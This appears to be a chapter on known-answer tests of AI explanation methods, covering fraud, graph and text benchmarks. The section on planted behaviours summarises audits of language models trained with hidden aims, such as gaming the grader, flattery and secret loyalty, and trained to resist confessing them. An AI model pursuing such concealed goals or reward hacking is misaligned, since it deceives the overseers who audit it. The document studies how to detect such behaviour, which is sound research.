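Most tests of explanations are known-answer tests. The tester checks an explanation on a case where they already know the right output, the rule behind the data, or a behaviour that someone trained into the model. What a good result shows depends on which of these the tester knows.

| What the tester knows | Example | What a good result supports |
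|---|---|---|
| The right output | Past payments, some of them fraudulent | The explanation helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones in cases like these |
| The rule in the data | Curves with an added peak or valley | The explanation finds the planted pattern, if the model uses it |
| A behaviour in the model | A model trained to flatter its users | The method can uncover this kind of behaviour when someone has planted it in this way |

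### When the reviewer knows the output

People who know how a case turned out can make a poor explanation seem sensible by supplying the reason themselves. For example, an explanation might identify a new delivery address as the most important feature of a payment. An analyst who knows that the payment was fraudulent can infer that a thief had the goods sent elsewhere, while one who knows that it was legitimate can infer that the customer moved house.

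Blinding prevents this. The experimenter hides the correct output until the reviewer has decided. If someone else then grades the reviewer's written comments, that person shouldn't know which explanation the reviewer saw.

The test also needs cases where the model was wrong. Suppose reviewers find the explanation convincing in 45 of 50 cases where the model was right and in 43 of 50 where it was wrong. Their approval would barely help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, because only 45 of the 88 outputs they accepted, or 51%, would be right.

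Experimenters can also keep the output and change the explanation. Baer and colleagues describe three earlier experiments that gave people deliberately wrong explanations in tasks about birds, architectural styles and logic puzzles. The wrong explanations made people less accurate, and in the bird task they harmed non-experts most. But the experiments measured how often people got the answer right with an AI's help, so the wrong explanations may only have changed how much people trusted the AI.

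Even a carefully blinded test of this kind can't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical classifier, which highlighted punctuation whenever it was wrong, would pass easily because users learned to reject its wrong outputs.

### Two features that always agree

Planting a rule in the data should help, because the tester then knows which feature determines the labels, but the model may have found another way to get them right.

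Suppose researchers invent a set of payments and label a payment as fraud whenever the card is foreign. Because of time differences, every foreign payment in their data happens at night and every domestic one happens during the day. One network learns to check the card's country, another learns to check the time, and both classify every payment correctly. The researchers then mark an explanation as right if it names the card's country, the feature they planted.

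| Network uses | Explanation names | Faithful? | Researchers' mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | Card | Yes | Right |
| Card | Time | No | Wrong |
| Time | Time | Yes | Wrong |
| Time | Card | No | Right |

For the network that uses the time, a faithful explanation fails the test and a false one passes. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two features would still coincide. The researchers need a payment that separates them, such as a foreign one at noon. The network that checks the card would classify it as fraud, and the network that checks the time would not.

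Baer and colleagues avoided this problem in their curve experiment by simulating the AI, so they knew what it based its decisions on, whereas researchers working with a trained network have to find that out.

### Graph networks that learned a different rule

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. To test explanations of networks that classify graphs, researchers often attach a small shape to a random graph and train a network to recognise the shape. In one popular benchmark, the shape is either a ring of five nodes or a "house", which is a square with a triangle for a roof. A good explanation is supposed to highlight the shape.

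Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer criticised this kind of test in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections. A network might output "ring" whenever it detects no house, so the ring itself would not affect the output. Part of a shape might be enough to identify it, so a faithful explanation would leave out the rest. If the network has learned the task badly, a good explanation method may get a poor score. A trivial method, such as highlighting the nearest nodes, may score well without reflecting the network's reasoning. Faber and colleagues still recommend artificial data, and created three benchmarks designed to avoid these problems.

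Faber and Wattenhofer later helped build a graph network that people can read, which made two of the problems visible. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) replaced the network's internal calculations with decision trees. On the benchmark with houses and rings, the network counted the nodes it had identified as part of a house. It classified the graph as "house" if there were at least five and as "ring" otherwise. It was right every time without having learned what a ring is. When the researchers calculated a heatmap for a graph with a ring, only one node in the ring received a high score.

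In another benchmark, the task is to identify the nodes that belong to rings attached to a branching tree. The readable network picked out nodes whose neighbours had exactly two links, which works because hardly any nodes outside the rings have two. It made its decision before any node could have received information about a whole ring, so an explanation that highlighted the whole ring would match the answer key but misdescribe the network.

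Answer keys for real data can be wrong too. MUTAG is a collection of molecules used to train networks to recognise chemicals that cause mutations. Several earlier papers had treated a group of one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms as the correct explanation. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains this group, so its presence can't distinguish those that cause mutations. Some researchers had confused MUTAG with a similarly named dataset. A simple rule based on how many links the atoms have classifies 89% of the molecules in MUTAG correctly.

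Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found a real case of two features that always agree. Because a house has six links and a five-node ring has five, the nodes in their benchmark average 2.08 links in every graph with a house and exactly 2 in every graph with a ring. A network can therefore classify every graph correctly from this average alone.

They trained three network designs, and all three classified every graph correctly. They then compared explanations from integrated gradients with two answer keys. One was the planted shape, and the other was the set of nodes with more than three links, which pull the average up. A score of 1 is perfect, and random explanations score about 0.5.

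| Network | Score against planted shape | Score against well-connected nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The echo state network had apparently learned to use the average. Someone who knew only about the planted shape would have concluded that integrated gradients explained this network rather poorly, but the explanations perfectly matched the rule based on the average. Fontanesi and colleagues found a second rule of this kind in three of the four benchmarks they tested.

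The convolutional network's explanations scored well against both keys, so they don't show which rule it used. Fontanesi and colleagues suggest that integrated gradients may also favour well-connected nodes whatever the network has learned. A more direct test would give each network a graph with a ring and one extra link elsewhere, so that the average is 2.08 but the graph contains no house.

Later benchmarks are meant to be more realistic. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules with known reasons for their labels, and it found limitations in existing methods for explaining graph networks. Real molecules make the task more relevant to drug discovery, but researchers still have to check that a network relies on the known reason and not on something correlated with it.

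### Shortcuts planted in text

Explanation methods can disagree completely about a single word. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe a film review containing the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest and a fourth put it in the middle.

To find out which methods work, Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts, which are simple rules that let a classifier get the label right without understanding the text. They inserted invented words, absent from the original data, at random places in copies of real reviews and comments. In the simplest version, one invented word meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In the second, these words counted only if another invented word was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two words.

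They also ran two checks that most of the graph benchmarks lacked. The first required a classifier trained on data with the shortcut to get almost every label right on new texts containing it, and the lowest accuracy was 99.7%. The second required a classifier trained only on the original data to do no better than guessing on the same texts, and it scored 50%. These results show that the first classifier had learned the shortcut and that nothing else in the texts would have been enough to predict the labels.

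The table gives the share of planted words in long film reviews that each method ranked at the top. LSTM is an older kind of network that processes text in sequence, and BERT is a language model from 2018.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
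| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All four methods almost always found the word that determined the label in the LSTM, but none did nearly as well when the label depended on two words. Gradient size, which some researchers had dismissed as too crude, was the best method for BERT and among the worst for the LSTM. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a method will do with another network or a slightly harder rule.

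Small settings also affected the scores. Replacing the baseline of zeros with BERT's marker for a hidden word raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.59 to 0.99 on the one-word shortcut. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so it has a list of gradients, which the software has to reduce to one score. Averaging the gradients lets positive and negative values cancel. When Bastings and colleagues did this for BERT, the method never scored above 0.46 on any dataset.

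A method can get a perfect score without showing how the highlighted words combine. With the word-order shortcut, a method could score 1.00 by highlighting the same two words whichever came first, even though reversing them changes the label. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two possible labels, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Models with a planted behaviour

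Researchers can also plant a behaviour in the model itself and ask an investigator who doesn't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have the hidden aim of earning high scores from the program that graded its answers in training, even where that program graded wrongly. Four teams investigated the model without being told the aim. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed.

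The audit showed that skilled people can find something they have not been told to look for. But it involved only one model and one aim. The successful teams also had the weights and the training data, so their success can't show how much explanations of the model's internal values contributed.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. The models often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two further kinds of training to discourage this, producing 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

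The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
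| Many varied openings for the model's own reply | 51.6% |
| Pushing internal values towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The most successful tools produce more samples of the model's behaviour for the investigator to read, but don't explain anything. Tools that read or change internal values helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any group of models.

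Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. People might do better or worse than Haiku.

The test is also unfair if a model rarely shows its planted behaviour, because an investigator who finds nothing may be right and still fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B did. Sheshadri and colleagues had used a looser standard and found that all 56 of their main models, which they built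 from a model larger than Qwen3-14B, showed the planted behaviour more than the original model did.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

A planted behaviour usually comes from brief training on one subject, whereas most behaviour that worries developers arises unintentionally from long training on mixed data. AuditBench's results suggest that this difference could matter, because even the two ways of planting the same behaviour led to different outcomes. With the best tool, investigators succeeded with more than 80% of the models trained on documents. The tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessions.

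*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator read many responses to real users' prompts, picked out something unexpected and tried to find the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It usually wrote that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9. The function actually picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it gives numbers from 2 to 11.

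The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading the model, and changed them to "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in 1 of 30 responses, down from 26 of 30. Each investigation involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about \$1 to \$2.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the results to test three tools that had helped in audits of planted behaviours: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal values). They gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to estimate how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15.

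Predictors did no better with any of the tools than they did by reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings made no difference. The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour without connecting them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

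This doesn't prove that planted behaviours are easier to explain, because the two tasks differ. An investigator in an audit has to discover a hidden behaviour, whereas in the test by Karvonen and colleagues the behaviour is already visible and only its cause is unknown. A tool that reveals what a model represents could help with the first task and be useless for the second. Still, success in audits doesn't guarantee that a tool will help a reviewer who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer.

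The same doubt applies to tests of written reasoning that use hints planted in prompts. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

### No mistakes in 50 cases

Suppose an explanation method passes a well-designed test with 50 cases and misleads nobody. The true rate of misleading explanations could still be well above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 50 randomly chosen cases is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

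$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

| Cases tested, none misleading | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bank that explains 10,000 refusals a year could therefore mislead as many as 580 customers, even with a method that gave no misleading explanations in 50 tests. If one of the 50 explanations had been misleading, the upper limit would rise from 5.8% to about 9%.

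The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the method will face. If 45 of the 50 were simple and five were complicated, the bank would learn very little about the complicated ones, since a method that got all five right could still have a failure rate of 45% on such cases. The bank would learn even less from 50 slightly different versions of one case.

Cases with known answers are rarely a random sample, because they are often the ones people could already solve. Suppose a hospital tests a method only on patients whose treatment all its specialists agree about, and these make up 80% of its patients. If the explanations never mislead doctors about these patients but do in 40% of the disputed cases, the test will find no problems. Yet 8% of all explanations will be misleading, all of them in the cases where doctors most need help.

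Adding the disputed cases isn't simple, because someone has to decide the right answer. Nobody knows what would have happened to a patient on a different dose, and the chess researchers had to treat AlphaZero's moves as correct.

### Predictions that need no answer key

Known-answer tests are still useful for exposing bad explanation methods. If one invented word determines a classifier's output and a method can't find it, there is little reason to trust that method with a real review. Passing is a reasonable minimum requirement, as long as the researchers have confirmed that the model uses the feature they planted.

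When no answer is known, a reviewer can still test what an explanation predicts. The explanation of Gemma's mistake predicted that changing the names would prevent it, and the experiment could have proved that wrong. A fraud analyst could likewise test an explanation by changing one detail of a payment and running the model again. The analyst wouldn't need to know whether the payment was fraudulent, because the test concerns only what the model does.

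Such a test needs some of the same precautions as a known-answer test. The reviewer should write down the prediction before seeing the result, and some of the changes should make no difference, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment. The test also needs specific edits and a comparison group without explanations. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once and behaviour that varied for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah after a small change in the prompt.

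Researchers could check the Alzheimer's blood test in a similar way. If delays in the laboratory produced the pattern of DNA fragments behind someone's high score, a second sample from that person, processed immediately, should give a lower score. Researchers could have this result long before anyone knew whether the person would develop the disease.

Waiting for the outcome shows whether the model's prediction was right. Doctors could, for example, follow people with high scores for years and see how many became ill. But a model can be right for reasons that have nothing to do with its explanation, so the outcome is evidence about the explanation only if a rival explanation predicted a different outcome. Some outcomes can also never be observed, such as whether the applicants a bank refused would have repaid their loans.

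Guo and colleagues argue that explanations should be judged by whether they improve decisions, which also requires known outcomes. Their method works only where researchers can define the true state of affairs and know it in enough cases. Where such data exist, the results are discouraging. In an analysis they cite of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which provided explanations, the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

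A reviewer who can rerun a model can see what a particular change does without an explanation, so the explanation is more useful for suggesting which change to try. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would alter their own behaviour, and they became considerably better at it, even on kinds of prompt not used in training. Training them to explain the causes in their own words had weaker and more mixed results. The yes-or-no predictions are easy to check, but the reviewer has to think of the edit first, whereas an explanation could point to a cause the reviewer hadn't considered.
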